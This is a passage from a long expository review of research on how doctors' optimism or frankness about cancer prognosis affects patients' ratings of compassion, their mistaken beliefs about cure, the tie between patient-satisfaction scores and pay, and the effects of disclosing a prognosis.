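Patients also rated the more optimistic doctor higher as a professional. After the more optimistic video, 63 patients rated the doctor as trustworthy, compared with 39 after the less optimistic one. For ability to provide care, the numbers were 73 and 50. When asked to choose, 57 patients preferred the more optimistic doctor, 22 preferred the less optimistic one, and 21 had no preference. Among the 79 who chose, 72% chose the more optimistic doctor, and an AI system trained on people's choices would learn from a majority like that. But 43 of the 100 patients did not prefer him, so it would be a mistake to say that cancer patients as a group want the more optimistic doctor.

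The 63 and 39 are easy to confuse with another result about trust. Before the videos, patients rated their trust in the medical profession in general, and those with more trust rated the doctor as more compassionate whichever message he gave. Each point less of trust on a ten-point scale was associated with a compassion score 1.75 points worse. Viale (2015), in *Communication of Bad News to Patients*, an editorial for oncology practitioners, confuses the two results and presents the 63 patients as evidence of trust in the profession, although they were rating one actor after a four-minute video.

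Tanco and colleagues measured anxiety and depression only before the videos and afterward asked only about the doctor, so we cannot tell from this trial whether either message changed the patients' mood. The patients may have thought the frank doctor less compassionate without being more upset by him, or both videos may have upset them. Other vignette experiments have measured anxiety after an explicit prognosis.

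### Why patients rated the second doctor better

Each doctor's median score was nine points better (lower) when patients saw him second. The frank doctor seen second (17) scored slightly better than the hopeful doctor seen first (19). The order of the videos mattered at least as much as the message, and it also affected which doctor patients preferred at the end. The main finding still holds because the viewing orders were balanced and the hopeful doctor scored seven points better in both positions.

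The same group had run two earlier trials on the doctor's posture, and patients in those trials also preferred whichever doctor they saw second. Tanco and colleagues suggest that people may need to hear a difficult conversation more than once before they can accept it, and that the second time, the doctor seems more thoughtful and the patient feels readier to make decisions. They call the finding preliminary because some other vignette studies did not show the same effect.

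It seems more likely that the first video shocked patients more than the second, whatever the doctor said, and that some of this shock lowered the first doctor's rating, than that patients judged the second doctor by comparison with the first. If they had been comparing, the frank doctor's rating should have been lower when he followed the hopeful one, but coming second raised both doctors' ratings equally.

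The frank doctor used the same words and gestures each time, but he scored 26 or 17 for compassion depending on whether patients saw him first or second. A compassion score can therefore depend a good deal on things other than the doctor's behaviour. The trial doesn't show that a doctor who returns to bad news at the next visit will seem kinder, because the second conversation came a few minutes after the first, with a different doctor, and concerned a fictional patient.

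### Why stated wishes did not predict the ratings

Before showing the videos, the researchers also asked patients whether they preferred detailed or general information, all of it or part of it, and a realistic or an optimistic message. None of these preferences was significantly associated with the compassion scores. This is surprising if patients who say they want a realistic doctor, as nearly all of Hagerty's did, really want one.

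One explanation is that the questions concern different things. A patient can want the truth about her illness and still be unsettled by a four-minute video in which a doctor tells another woman that there is no more treatment. She may rate him as cold and distant, yet still choose to hear what he had to say if the illness were her own.

The statistics are another reason for caution. Tanco and colleagues tested whether patients with a given preference gave higher or lower compassion scores. Suppose instead that patients who wanted realism rated the frank doctor two points below the optimistic one, and those who wanted optimism rated him twelve points below. The two groups' average scores could still be similar, even though their preferences had a large effect on how they compared the doctors. Finding this effect would have required comparing the gap between the doctors in each group, and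 the paper reports no such comparison. With only 100 patients, the effect would also have been hard to detect.

The trial suggests that doctors who are realistic may get poor ratings even from patients who say they want realism. It gives little support to the cynical view that patients ask for honesty out of politeness and really want comfort.

### What the hopeful doctor added

Suppose a year has passed and Mrs Doyle's chemotherapy has stopped working. She spends much of the day in bed. Dr Lind could tell her that no further treatment would help, or he could add that if she gets her strength back they might look at other drugs. Nothing in the second version is false, and he could say either in the same gentle voice.

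The trial kept the voice as constant as possible, so its result is not about tone. "Optimistic" can describe either a doctor's manner or what he predicts. When researchers in *Clinician views on optimism and empathy in primary care consultations* asked clinicians about encouraging optimism, the clinicians talked instead about damping down unrealistic expectations, such as being cured of osteoarthritis. A doctor can have a hopeful manner without predicting anything unlikely, but the Houston trial did not test the effect of manner.

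The scripts differed in content in several ways at once. The optimistic one held out a possible treatment, replaced an explicit statement with a vaguer one, and gave the patient a goal, getting stronger, which implies that the doctor expects to see her again. Patients may have been responding to any of these differences, and some may have been glad that the doctor was not giving up on her. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a third script in which the doctor says plainly that chemotherapy is over and is just as definite about what he will do for her next.

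Whether the added content was also misleading depends on how likely the woman was to get stronger. "If you improve, we may be able to treat you" can be true even when improvement is very unlikely, but a patient who doesn't know that will probably hear it as a plan, much as Mrs Doyle mistook her one in three chance for a chance of cure. The researchers had written the patient as a poor candidate for further therapy, and in a later paper they called this kind of doctor "inappropriately optimistic". *Truthfulness of More Optimistic vs Less Optimistic Messages* (Surbone, 2015), a published comment, also discussed the truthfulness of the two messages.

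In the hopeful doctor's defence, some weak patients do recover enough for treatment, so a doctor who rules it out may be wrong. But a careful doctor could mention the possibility and say that it is unlikely. The hopeful doctor's message is questionable because it is vague about the odds.

The woman was equally ill in both videos, although Bangor Daily News wrote of a doctor with good news and a doctor with bad news. The doctors differed in what they told her, which a doctor can control. One told her where she stood and the other left her with a rosier picture, and patients thought the second was more compassionate and more trustworthy. Patients who had seen only one video could not check what the doctor said, so their ratings reflect how it felt to hear it.

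The videos were also designed to differ in what the doctor said about treatment, not about life expectancy. The trial does not show that patients rate a doctor lower for estimating how long they will live, although people often cite it in discussions of prognosis. Neither video includes anything like Dr Lind's silence about the ten months.

Oncologists can offer hope honestly. *The Use of Expectancy and Empathy When Communicating With Patients*, an observational study of consultations, found that oncologists treating advanced breast cancer often prepared patients for a bad outcome while trying to offer some perspective, an approach known as hoping for the best and preparing for the worst. A systematic review, *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, describes an experiment in which patients judged a survival estimate with a best, a typical and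 a worst case to be more reassuring and less upsetting than a median alone. Both approaches include the bad possibility, but the Houston trial tested neither, so it doesn't show whether a doctor who used them would have closed the seven-point gap.

### Ratings after a worse outcome

A hopeful message might lose its appeal if it turns out to be wrong. In *The effect of message content and clinical outcome*, the same group (Tanco, Azhar and colleagues) tested this with 128 patients with advanced cancer, again from an outpatient supportive care centre. They randomly assigned participants to a video with a more optimistic or a less optimistic doctor. Participants rated the doctor, learned from a short account that the patient in the video had done badly, and rated him again.

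The bad outcome hardly affected how compassionate either doctor seemed. The average change was 1.7 points for the hopeful doctor and 0.9 for the frank one, and neither was statistically significant. With groups of roughly 64, a shift of up to about four points for the hopeful doctor would fit the data, but that is smaller than the gap between the two doctors in the first trial.

Other ratings fell. Patients' overall impression dropped by 0.79 points for the hopeful doctor and 1.17 for the frank doctor, and their ratings of professionalism dropped by 0.88 and 0.76 respectively. Patients thought less of the frank doctor even though he had promised nothing and the outcome was consistent with what he had said. They may have blamed him for the outcome, or the sad ending may have lowered everything they rated afterwards.

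Patients also became slightly less willing to choose the hopeful doctor for themselves or for their family, with a statistically significant drop of 0.29 points in each case, but they still seem to have thought him kind. If so, a doctor would learn little about whether his optimism had served patients well by asking them how compassionate he seemed, even after the outcome was known.

The experiment could not reproduce the harm false hope does to a real patient. Reading that a stranger has died is very different from finding that you have no time left to say goodbye, which many of the Dutch families regretted. People who had lived through that might rate a hopeful doctor much more harshly, but a one-afternoon experiment cannot include them.

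### Forty seconds of added compassion

The compassion scale comes from an older experiment that varied the doctor's manner but not the medical information. Fogarty, Curbow and colleagues (1999), in *Can 40 seconds of compassion reduce patient anxiety?*, recruited 123 women who had survived breast cancer and 87 who had never had cancer. Half of each group watched a standard video in which a doctor described high-dose and low-dose chemotherapy for metastatic breast cancer, with their risks, side effects and chances of survival.

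The other women watched the same consultation with two short segments added. According to *Less than a minute of physician compassion can reduce anxiety*, a summary by AHRQ, the American health research agency that helped fund the study, the doctor in these segments acknowledged the patient's concerns and said they would face the illness together. The doctor also recognised how hard it was to decide under uncertainty, touched the patient's hand and tried to reassure her.

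The mean compassion score was 220 with the added segments and 137 without them. A higher score is better here, and the scoring differs from the Houston version. Both videos made the women more anxious, but those who saw the compassionate version were less anxious afterward, scoring 40 against 45 after adjustment for their initial anxiety.

The compassionate version made the women feel better and think better of the doctor, but it did not help them remember the information, which both groups recalled poorly, or change which treatment they would choose. The abstract reports that women thought the compassionate doctor better at encouraging questions and involving the patient in decisions, but a scoping review, *Compassion*, lists these as the two attributes that did not improve.

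Fogarty and colleagues kept the information the same and added kindness, which raised the doctor's rating. When Tanco and colleagues kept the doctor equally kind but removed a hope of treatment, the rating fell. A poor score can therefore come from a cold doctor or from a kind doctor with bad news, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. A hospital that sent all its low scorers on a communication course would include some who scored low because they had bad news for dying patients.

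Still, Fogarty's result suggests that a frank doctor has some room to improve his rating honestly, since none of the segments that AHRQ describes required the doctor to change the odds he gave. But the Houston doctors already made five empathic statements each, and further statements might raise their ratings less.

### A German trial with parents of preterm babies

The closest later test outside the United States involved parents instead of cancer patients. In *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents*, Forth, Hammerle and colleagues (2024) recruited 220 parents at a hospital in Mainz, Germany, whose babies had weighed under 1,500 grams at birth and survived. The babies had been in intensive care an average of about six years earlier.

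The parents watched two videos of a doctor telling a couple that their very premature baby had a severe bleed in the brain. In both, the doctor gave a 50% chance of survival and, if the baby survived, a 50% chance of impairment. In one video the doctor spoke of the chance of surviving and of being unimpaired, and in the other of the risk of dying and of surviving with an impairment.

Of the 220 parents, 196 (89.1%) preferred the optimistic version. Parents rated compassion on a version of the Houston scale, reversed so that scores ran from 5 to 50 and higher was better. After their first video, they gave the optimistic doctor an average of 34.5 and the pessimistic one 14.9, a gap almost three times as large as in Houston. They also found the optimistic doctor more professional.

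The Mainz result resembles the Houston one, but the two experiments changed different things. The Houston experiment varied the message and kept the doctor's manner the same. In Mainz the facts stayed the same, but the doctor's voice and expression were matched to the wording, so the pessimistic doctor also sounded grimmer. Forth and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Part of the gap in ratings is therefore probably due to warmth, and the gap cannot show how much patients reward a more hopeful set of facts. It does show that a doctor can give the same true odds and come across as far more or far less compassionate.

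The order effect appeared here too, as 96% of parents preferred the optimistic version when they saw it second and 82% when they saw it first. Unlike in Houston, parents' general preference for optimism was associated with their choice of video. But they seem to have stated that preference after watching, when they already knew which doctor they liked, whereas the Houston patients stated theirs beforehand.

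Forth and colleagues measured parents' anxiety before and after each video, and it did not follow the compassion ratings. On a scale from 5 to 20, anxiety rose from about 7.5 to 13.1 after the optimistic video and to 13.7 after the pessimistic one. Parents thought one doctor far kinder, but both videos made them about equally anxious. The framing mattered only in the second video, when an optimistic version after a pessimistic one brought anxiety down to 11.2. Compassion ratings are evidently a poor guide to how a message makes someone feel, at least the first time they hear it.

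Parents who saw the optimistic version had four times the odds of correctly recalling the chance of survival, compared with those who saw the pessimistic one. They were also more hopeful about the baby, although both groups had heard the same numbers. Parents who misremembered the risk of impairment tended to remember it as lower than it was. The trial excluded bereaved parents, who Forth and colleagues concede might have preferred the pessimistic doctor.

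It is unclear how far these findings apply in other countries. The Houston patients all spoke English and 78% were white. *Communication in Cancer Care in Asia* cites a systematic review in which Asian patients were less keen than Westerners to discuss life expectancy and more keen to have relatives present when they heard bad news. A frank doctor might well fare worse with such patients. The Houston experiment also asked relatives to leave or keep silent, which would make it a poor imitation of these patients' consultations.

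### Seeming compassionate and caring well

Tanco and colleagues define compassion as a deep awareness of the suffering of others together with the desire to alleviate it. The doctors in their study were played by actors with no real patients, so the scores could only measure how compassionate the doctors seemed. Perceived compassion matters because a patient who thinks her doctor is cold may stop confiding in him. But caring well also includes controlling her symptoms, telling her what she needs to know to make decisions, and being there after treatment stops.

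In ordinary medicine, high compassion ratings and good care probably go together. *Machine Learning to Identify Physician Actions Associated with Patient Experience of Compassion* covered 1,025 patients at two emergency departments, who rated their doctor's compassion and reported which of 27 behaviours the doctor had shown. Listening carefully to the patient was the behaviour most strongly linked to a good rating, and it usually makes someone a better doctor. But the same patients supplied both the rating and the report, so some may have remembered a doctor as a good listener because they had liked him. *More than a feeling?*, a New Zealand study, also concludes that patients recognise compassion in concrete techniques that doctors can use.

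Perceived compassion is also not the same as satisfaction. *Development and Validation of a Tool to Measure Patient Assessment* describes a newer five-item questionnaire whose scores correlated only moderately with patients' ratings of communication and overall satisfaction. The questionnaire still records only what the patient perceives. The evidence that compassion improves outcomes has a similar weakness. An updated scoping review, *Compassion in healthcare*, describes four studies of this effect, three of which relied entirely on patients' own accounts of benefits such as relief from distress.

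Seeming compassionate and caring well are most likely to conflict when a patient has incurable cancer, because the news that helps her plan is often news she would rather not hear. In most consultations, a doctor who wants good ratings would behave the same way as one who wants the patient to understand, but in this case they would behave differently. Bruera thought it unfortunate but a fact of life that a doctor who gives bad news may seem less compassionate, and Tanco and colleagues suggest that fear of this may explain why doctors are reluctant to give such news. That is plausible, but the trial tested patients' ratings and not doctors' motives.

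Knowing the doctor might reduce the penalty for bad news. In a commentary printed with the trial, the oncologist Teresa Gilewski asked whether patients would see the doctor differently in person, in a longer discussion, at another stage of the illness or if they already knew him. The researchers had similar doubts, since their patients had heard bad news many times and had never met the doctors on the screen. Dr Lind has known Mrs Doyle for months. She might take bad news from him as a sign of respect, or it might hurt more because she had counted on him.

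Viale, who had always tried to be honest with her patients, wrote that the Houston result "gave me pause". She still asked whether clinicians cheat patients by not answering honestly. She proposed telling patients at the very start that difficult questions may come up, and asking how they would want to hear the answers. The doctor then knows what the patient wants before there is any bad news to give, and before either of them has a reason to avoid the subject.

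## High ratings for communication and mistaken beliefs about cure

In Houston, patients rated actors discussing a stranger's illness, whereas Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, studied patients who rated their own doctors. Those who gave the highest scores for communication were more likely to be mistaken about whether chemotherapy could cure them. People often cite this finding as a warning about patient ratings, and sometimes overstate it.

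### A telephone survey of 1,193 patients

The patients came from a large American study of people diagnosed with lung or colorectal (bowel) cancer between 2003 and 2005. Weeks and colleagues selected those whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis, who were alive four months later and who had chosen chemotherapy. This left 710 people with lung cancer and 483 with colorectal cancer. Chemotherapy could prolong their lives by weeks or months but could not cure them.

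Professional interviewers telephoned the patients four to seven months after diagnosis, or spoke to a relative or other surrogate if the patient was too ill. They asked what the patient had thought after talking with the doctors about chemotherapy: "how likely did you think it was that chemotherapy would ... cure your cancer". The possible answers were "very likely", "somewhat likely", "a little likely", "not at all likely" and "don't know". Weeks and colleagues accepted only "not at all likely" as accurate, and counted "don't know" and refusals as inaccurate. By this standard, 69% of the patients with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer answered inaccurately.

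The interviewers also asked how often the doctors had listened carefully, explained things in a way the patient could understand, given as much information about treatment as the patient wanted, encouraged questions, and shown courtesy and respect. The researchers turned the five answers into a score from 0 to 100. About a third of the patients gave their doctors a perfect score.

| Patient's score for the doctors' communication | Inaccurate answers, lung cancer | Inaccurate answers, colorectal cancer |
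|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 61% | 72% |
| 80 to 99 | 69% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 85% |

After adjusting for cancer type, age, race, education, income and other factors, the researchers found that patients who gave a perfect score had 1.90 times the odds of an inaccurate answer as those who scored their doctors below 80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.72). Their likelihood of being mistaken was only about a fifth higher (74% against 61%), not nearly double. Because most of the patients who gave the lowest scores were also mistaken, the link with ratings can account for only a small part of the misunderstanding.

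If an interviewer had telephoned Mrs Doyle, she could honestly have given Dr Lind a perfect score. He listened, he was courteous, and he told her everything she asked about. The survey asked whether patients got as much information as they wanted, and she did, though she did not get the information she needed. She would then probably have called a cure "somewhat likely", because she thinks her chance is one in three.

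### What patients mean by "a little likely"

A patient who answers "a little likely" may think she has a real chance of cure, or she may accept that cure is almost out of the question but dislike the finality of "not at all". Weeks and colleagues describe the accurate belief both as understanding that chemotherapy is "not at all likely" to cure and as understanding that it is "very unlikely" to. "A little likely" is wrong by the first description but arguably right by the second. A later paper, *Accuracy of curability expectations in patients with gastrointestinal cancers*, makes the result sound stronger by summarising it as most patients expecting a cure, when the survey found only that most did not rule one out.

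This problem affects the 69% and the 81% much more than it affects the link with ratings. When Weeks and colleagues counted only "very likely" as inaccurate, they got similar results, except for education, which had made no significant difference in the main analysis. The odds of answering "very likely" were now about half as high for patients with a college degree as for patients who had not finished high school. Less educated patients were apparently more often confident of a cure, while patients at every level of education were reluctant to rule it out.

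Some patients may also have been answering a different question from the one the interviewer asked. *Talking with Patients about Dying*, a letter to the journal by Weinfurt, Kim and Meropol (2013), described their research with patients in early trials of cancer drugs. Patients gave higher estimates when asked about their own chance of benefit than when asked how many people in a group would benefit. The most optimistic patients commonly explained their answers by saying it was important to express a positive attitude, rather than presenting them as an assessment of their prognosis.

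Weeks and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled and empathic interviewer who probed further might have found more awareness. But the interviewers assured patients that their doctors would not see the answers, and between 20% and 30% of patients told a stranger on the telephone that a cure was not at all likely. Patients whose first course of chemotherapy had ended were not significantly more realistic than those still having it, which is surprising if their hopes depended mainly on how far along they were in treatment. However, the interviewers asked what patients had thought after talking with their doctors, so some may have reported an earlier belief.

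Some patients today could correctly expect a chance of cure, but those in the American survey fell ill before immunotherapy was available.

### How many patients expect a cure

Estimates from other studies range from about one patient in six to almost nine in ten, partly because researchers ask different questions. *Assessment Tools to Examine Illness Understanding in Patients with Advanced Cancer*, a 2025 review, found that nine randomised trials had asked patients about the intent of their treatment in nine different ways. Some questions were about whether cure was a goal of treatment, and others were about how likely it was.

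The largest recent study is a Spanish one, *Clinicians’ and Advanced Cancer Patients’ Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity* (Lee, Jiménez-Fonseca and colleagues, 2023), which recruited 986 patients between 2020 and 2023, at their first visit to an oncologist. None was a candidate for curative treatment. In a take-home questionnaire, patients rated from 0 to 100 how likely the treatment was to help cure the cancer, and 74% gave a figure above 50. Their oncologists gave a figure above 50 for only 13% of the patients, but the oncologists' average was 37, which is strangely high for patients considered incurable. A fifth of the patients had locally advanced disease that had not spread to distant organs, and some doctors may have taken "help cure" to include shrinking the tumour. *Expectations concerning cancer treatment*, a 2024 study of advanced lung cancer that used the same scale,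 also found a wide gap, with averages of 81 for patients and 44 for oncologists.

A much smaller study in Vienna, often called EXPECT, also found very high expectations of cure (Minichsdorfer, Zeller and colleagues, 2020, *Expectations and perception of cancer treatment goals in previously untreated patients*). It surveyed 101 people about to begin treatment, which was palliative for 34 of them. Of the 30 palliative patients who answered the question about cure, 26 believed "moderately" or "strongly" that the treatment would cure them.

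Patients had the same misunderstanding long before they could look up their disease on the internet. For *Cancer patients' perceptions of their disease and its treatment*, Mackillop, Stewart and colleagues (1988) interviewed 100 patients at a Canadian clinic. Of the 48 receiving palliative treatment, 16 thought the doctor was trying to cure them.

| Study | What researchers asked | Answer they treated as mistaken | Share of patients |
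|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks and colleagues | How likely chemotherapy was to cure | Anything except "not at all likely" | 69% (lung), 81% (colorectal) |
| Minichsdorfer and colleagues | Whether the treatment would cure | "Moderately" or "strongly" | 87% |
| Lee and colleagues | Chance, from 0 to 100, that treatment would help cure | Above 50 | 74% |
| Paiva and colleagues | Chance of cure | Above one half | 73% |
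| Paiva and colleagues, same study | Main goal of treatment | Cure | 15.5% |
| Mackillop and colleagues | The doctor's aim | Cure | 33% |

Patients name cure much less often when researchers ask about the goal of treatment than when they ask about the chance of cure. The two Brazilian rows show this within one study, so differences between countries or hospitals cannot explain it. A patient may know that her doctor is not aiming for a cure and still think she has a good chance of one. The Spanish and Austrian cut-offs are also stricter than the American one, because a patient who thought a cure was slightly possible would not have counted as mistaken. Weeks and colleagues would have reported lower percentages if they had used a similar cut-off.

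The newest studies are hard to compare with earlier ones. In *Accurate prognostic awareness is associated with increased emotional distress in Latino patients*, a Chilean study from 2025, 49% of 201 patients with advanced cancer believed their cancer could be cured. In *Feasibility of Patient- and Caregiver-Reported Outcome Measures in Incurable Cancer* (2026), only 17% of patients thought their cancer would likely be "cured completely", and nearly all felt that their oncologist respected their wishes about information. The 17% figure may reflect progress since 2012, or patients may just be less willing to agree to a phrase as strong as "cured completely". *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy* (2021) had already found rates of 21% among patients and 36% among their relatives.

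Patients can also be wrong about the current state of their disease. *Exploring perceptual disparities* (2026) compared the views of patients with colorectal cancer and the professionals treating them. Of 58 palliative patients whose cancer was progressing, 21 knew it, 21 thought the disease was under control and 16 were unsure. Such mistakes matter for planning, whatever the patient believes about a cure.

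### Why high ratings and mistaken beliefs might go together

Weeks and colleagues suggest that patients see doctors as better communicators when the doctors are more optimistic about chemotherapy. The Houston experiment, in which the hopeful doctor scored better, supports this. But the American survey has no recordings of consultations or reports from the doctors, so it is unknown whether the patients with mistaken beliefs had seen the more optimistic doctors.

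Some patients may instead be hopeful about most things, including their doctors and their chance of cure. A perfect score requires the most favourable answer to all five questions, which hopeful patients may be more likely to give. Some evidence suggests that outlook affects ratings. Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, analysed a survey of nearly 52,000 American adults and found that scoring ten points better on a mental health scale was associated with 53% higher odds of being in the quarter most satisfied with their doctors.

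The Spanish study offers a partial test. Patients who expected a cure rated their relationship with the oncologist somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.20, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was about the same for patients who expected a better quality of life (0.23) or relief from symptoms (0.19). Most oncologists shared those two expectations, so good ratings went with favourable expectations whether or not they were mistaken. This could be because hopeful patients rate doctors higher, or because patients give higher ratings to doctors who speak encouragingly about all three outcomes. Expecting many side effects was unrelated to the ratings (0.03), which is some evidence against a generally optimistic outlook explaining everything.

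These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.20 means that expectations of cure are associated with about 4% of the variation in ratings. Lee and colleagues do not report whether patients rated oncologists more highly when the oncologists expected more from the treatment. That comparison would have helped show whether higher ratings are associated with the doctor's optimism or the patient's.

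Trust may also stop a patient from asking about her prognosis. She assumes, as one of the Swedish patients did, that her doctor would tell her anything important, so she stays mistaken and gives him a high score. A patient who doubts her doctor may press him, learn that the cancer is incurable and mark him down, either because of the news or because of her earlier doubts. The doctor may have volunteered much the same information to every patient, and the difference was how hard they questioned him.

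A cross-sectional survey, which collects all its data at one time, can show how often mistaken beliefs and high ratings occur together. Researchers can also check whether a third factor they measured, such as income, accounts for the link. But if a patient reports her belief and her rating in the same telephone call, they cannot tell which came first, or whether her trust or temperament produced both. The ratings also covered all the months since diagnosis, during which she might have seen several doctors.

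To separate the explanations, researchers would need to record consultations and ask the same patients several times for their ratings and their beliefs about cure. They could then see whether a patient's rating falls after a frank conversation, and whether patients who ask few questions later give high scores. They would also need several patients for each doctor, because a doctor whom both gloomy and cheerful patients rate highly is probably doing something to earn those ratings.

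The Vienna study can't show that mistaken patients rate their doctors more highly. Around 92% of its patients were satisfied with the information they received, but that figure includes the two-thirds whose treatment was meant to cure. The palliative patients were slightly less satisfied with how clearly the doctor had explained things, averaging 3.6 out of 4 against 3.9 for the curative patients. Minichsdorfer and colleagues did not compare the ratings of palliative patients who expected a cure with those of the four who did not, and a comparison with four people would have shown little anyway. Their questionnaire had also not yet been validated. The palliative patients still gave their doctors high marks, though, so the study does show that a high rating is compatible with a serious misunderstanding.

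Mackillop and colleagues found that doctors frequently failed to notice their patients' misconceptions, so Dr Lind may not notice Mrs Doyle's. If she gives him a perfect score, the feedback will reassure him about the consultation in which she formed her mistaken belief.

### When scores affect pay

The five questions in the American survey came from CAHPS, a family of patient surveys that American health plans and public programmes use to compare providers. The hospital version, HCAHPS, has affected what Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays hospitals since October 2012. Gurmukteshwar Singh, a doctor in Massachusetts, overstated this effect in a letter printed with that of Weinfurt and colleagues, writing that the ratings determine what Medicare pays. According to a 2016 presentation by Hays, the survey made up 30% of the score used to adjust hospital payments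 in fiscal year 2014. A later paper on Italian hospitals, *Patient satisfaction, patients leaving hospital against medical advice and mortality*, gives the share as 25%.

Few oncologists have their own pay tied directly to this survey. It covers hospital stays, while patients such as Mrs Doyle usually see their oncologist in a clinic. But similar ratings affect doctors in other ways. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* notes that Medicare also uses them in rating private insurance plans and in contracts with groups of providers. Fenton and colleagues point out that health plans use satisfaction surveys to set doctors' bonuses, and that some consumer websites compare doctors by these ratings alone.

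Suppose that Dr Lind's hospital sends him his communication score every quarter and pays a bonus to the top third. He could try to raise his score without lying, by putting off the talk about prognosis until after the survey or talking a little longer about the one patient in three whose tumours shrink. He may not notice that he is doing it. If high scores go with mistaken beliefs because hopeful patients rate every doctor higher, these habits would not raise his score, and the bonus would go partly to doctors who happen to have cheerful patients. The bonus would still be unfair to a colleague who has many dying patients and tells them they are dying.

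There is some evidence that such incentives change what doctors do. Fenton and colleagues cite a study in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute back pain, which patients often want but rarely need. Nobody has shown in the same way that bonuses make oncologists less frank. Weeks and colleagues warned only that honest oncologists may be at risk of lower ratings. In an editorial on the Weeks study, Thomas Smith and Dan Longo saw a real risk that efforts to please patients would displace frank discussion of the prognosis, but added that in their experience patients rarely leave a practice to find a less truthful doctor. This is reassuring but not strong evidence, because their patients are the people who stayed with them.

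### The dispute over satisfaction and mortality

Singh also cited a more alarming result from the same paper by Fenton and colleagues, that satisfied patients die sooner. The researchers divided adults who had seen a doctor in the past year into quarters by satisfaction, using four questions about how the doctors communicated and one overall rating of care. They then measured how much care these people used in the following year and, for 36,428 of them, tracked deaths over an average of 3.9 years.

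The most satisfied quarter of patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission than the least satisfied quarter, and their care cost 8.8% more. Their risk of death was 26% higher after adjustment for age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of care (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). The two middle quarters did not differ significantly from the least satisfied, so the risk did not rise steadily with satisfaction. The interval is wide partly because only 1,396 people died.

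Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors who give patients the tests and treatments they ask for may please them while exposing them to harm without benefit. Critics objected that sicker people may depend more on their doctors, and so be both more satisfied and more likely to die. *Patient Satisfaction and Quality of Care*, a short account of the debate, reports that critics also pointed to studies linking satisfaction with better outcomes, including lower mortality in hospital. Fenton and colleagues answered the first objection by leaving out patients in poor health with several chronic diseases, which raised the most satisfied patients' excess risk of death from 26% to 44%. The most satisfied people had also reported better physical and mental health at the start. But a survey cannot measure every sign of serious illness, and someone with a newly found cancer may have only one chronic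 disease and so not have been left out. The team re-examined the question with data up to 2015 in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019), acknowledging that the earlier study had few deaths and that critics thought it had not adjusted enough for illness.

Most of the other research points the opposite way. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, concluded from the literature that patients with better experiences of care tend to follow recommended treatment more closely, have better clinical outcomes and use less care. Hays, one of its authors, lists the review among the responses that the team behind CAHPS had to make to critics, so its authors had a stake in the answer. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes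 a review of 55 studies by Doyle and colleagues that appears independent. In that review, 77% of the results linked good experience with safer or more effective care, 22% showed no link and fewer than 1% showed a negative one. These must be percentages of results, not studies, because one study out of 55 would be nearly 2%.

Researchers cannot assign patients to be satisfied or dissatisfied, and according to the primer, this is why the dispute persists. But they can randomly assign what doctors say or do, as the Houston researchers did, and then measure both satisfaction and outcomes. Detecting an effect on mortality would take a very large trial.

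Neither side's evidence shows much about oncologists. Fenton and colleagues studied the general population, so their result gives no reason to think that a hopeful doctor shortens the life of a patient with cancer. The positive average across 55 studies is also a poor guide, because good ratings and good care are most likely to conflict when the cancer is incurable.

Fenton and colleagues proposed keeping the surveys but relaxing the incentives, so that doctors could talk truthfully about things like substance abuse or unnecessary tests even if some patients disliked it. Weeks and colleagues, replying to Singh, wrote that the best doctors are both honest and compassionate, and that a measure used to hold doctors to account should be able to identify both qualities. A hospital could come closer to this by checking what patients understood as well as how they felt. *First impressions* (2023)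 measured both after first consultations for digestive cancers. Satisfaction was generally high, but patients agreed with their doctor about the intent of treatment in only 66.8% of cases and about the prognosis in 59.8%.

Paying doctors for that agreement, however, would give them a reason to press a prognosis on patients who have said they don't want to hear it. Doctors would also lose money when patients who do understand their prognosis still tell interviewers that they expect a cure, as some will. The hospital would do better to give Dr Lind the result privately, while Mrs Doyle is still his patient and he can ask her what she thinks the chemotherapy is for.

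## What an honest prognosis does to mood, hope and trust

If Dr Lind asks Mrs Doyle what the chemotherapy is for, she will probably say it may cure her. He could then explain that it can't, and that he expects her to live less than a year. Oncologists often worry that such a conversation will depress the patient, take away her hope or damage her trust in them.

Some studies have tested these worries by comparing patients whose doctors told them the prognosis with patients whose doctors did not. These studies of disclosure mostly find no harm. Others study awareness by comparing patients who know their prognosis with patients who don't, and some of these find that patients who know are more anxious or have a worse quality of life. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because many patients don't know their prognosis even after being told, and many others know it without having been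 told.

### Being told and knowing

*Outcomes of Prognostic Disclosure* (Enzinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 590 Americans between 2002 and 2008. All had metastatic cancer that had progressed despite chemotherapy, and they lived a median of 5.4 months after the interview. Only 104 (17.6%) said their doctors had talked with them about how much time they had left, although 71% of the patients said they would want to know if the doctor knew. 37% had discussed what care they wanted at the end of life, which may be easier to talk about than how much time is left.

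The interviewers also asked patients to describe their own health. Of those who recalled an estimate, 60.8% called themselves terminally ill, so about four in ten did not, despite having been told. Of the others, 28.7% called themselves terminally ill, and some of them had probably worked it out from their own decline, as the Dutch patients did.

Patients' awareness of their prognosis also seems to fade if nobody renews it. *Discussions of Life Expectancy and Changes in Illness Understanding* (Epstein, Prigerson and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with 178 patients before and after a visit to discuss a scan. Their oncologists expected them to die within six months. Patients scored one point for acknowledging each of four facts: that they were terminally ill, that the cancer was incurable, that it was at a late stage, and that they had months, not years, to live. Before the visit, only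 5% scored four. Patients who recalled discussing the prognosis for the first time at the latest visit gained 0.62 points on average. Those who had discussed it only at earlier visits gained 0.15, which could be chance. The group that gained most had only 18 patients, and a patient may remember a conversation better because she understood it. But the Swedish patients had also heard the prognosis at the start and later lost sight of it.

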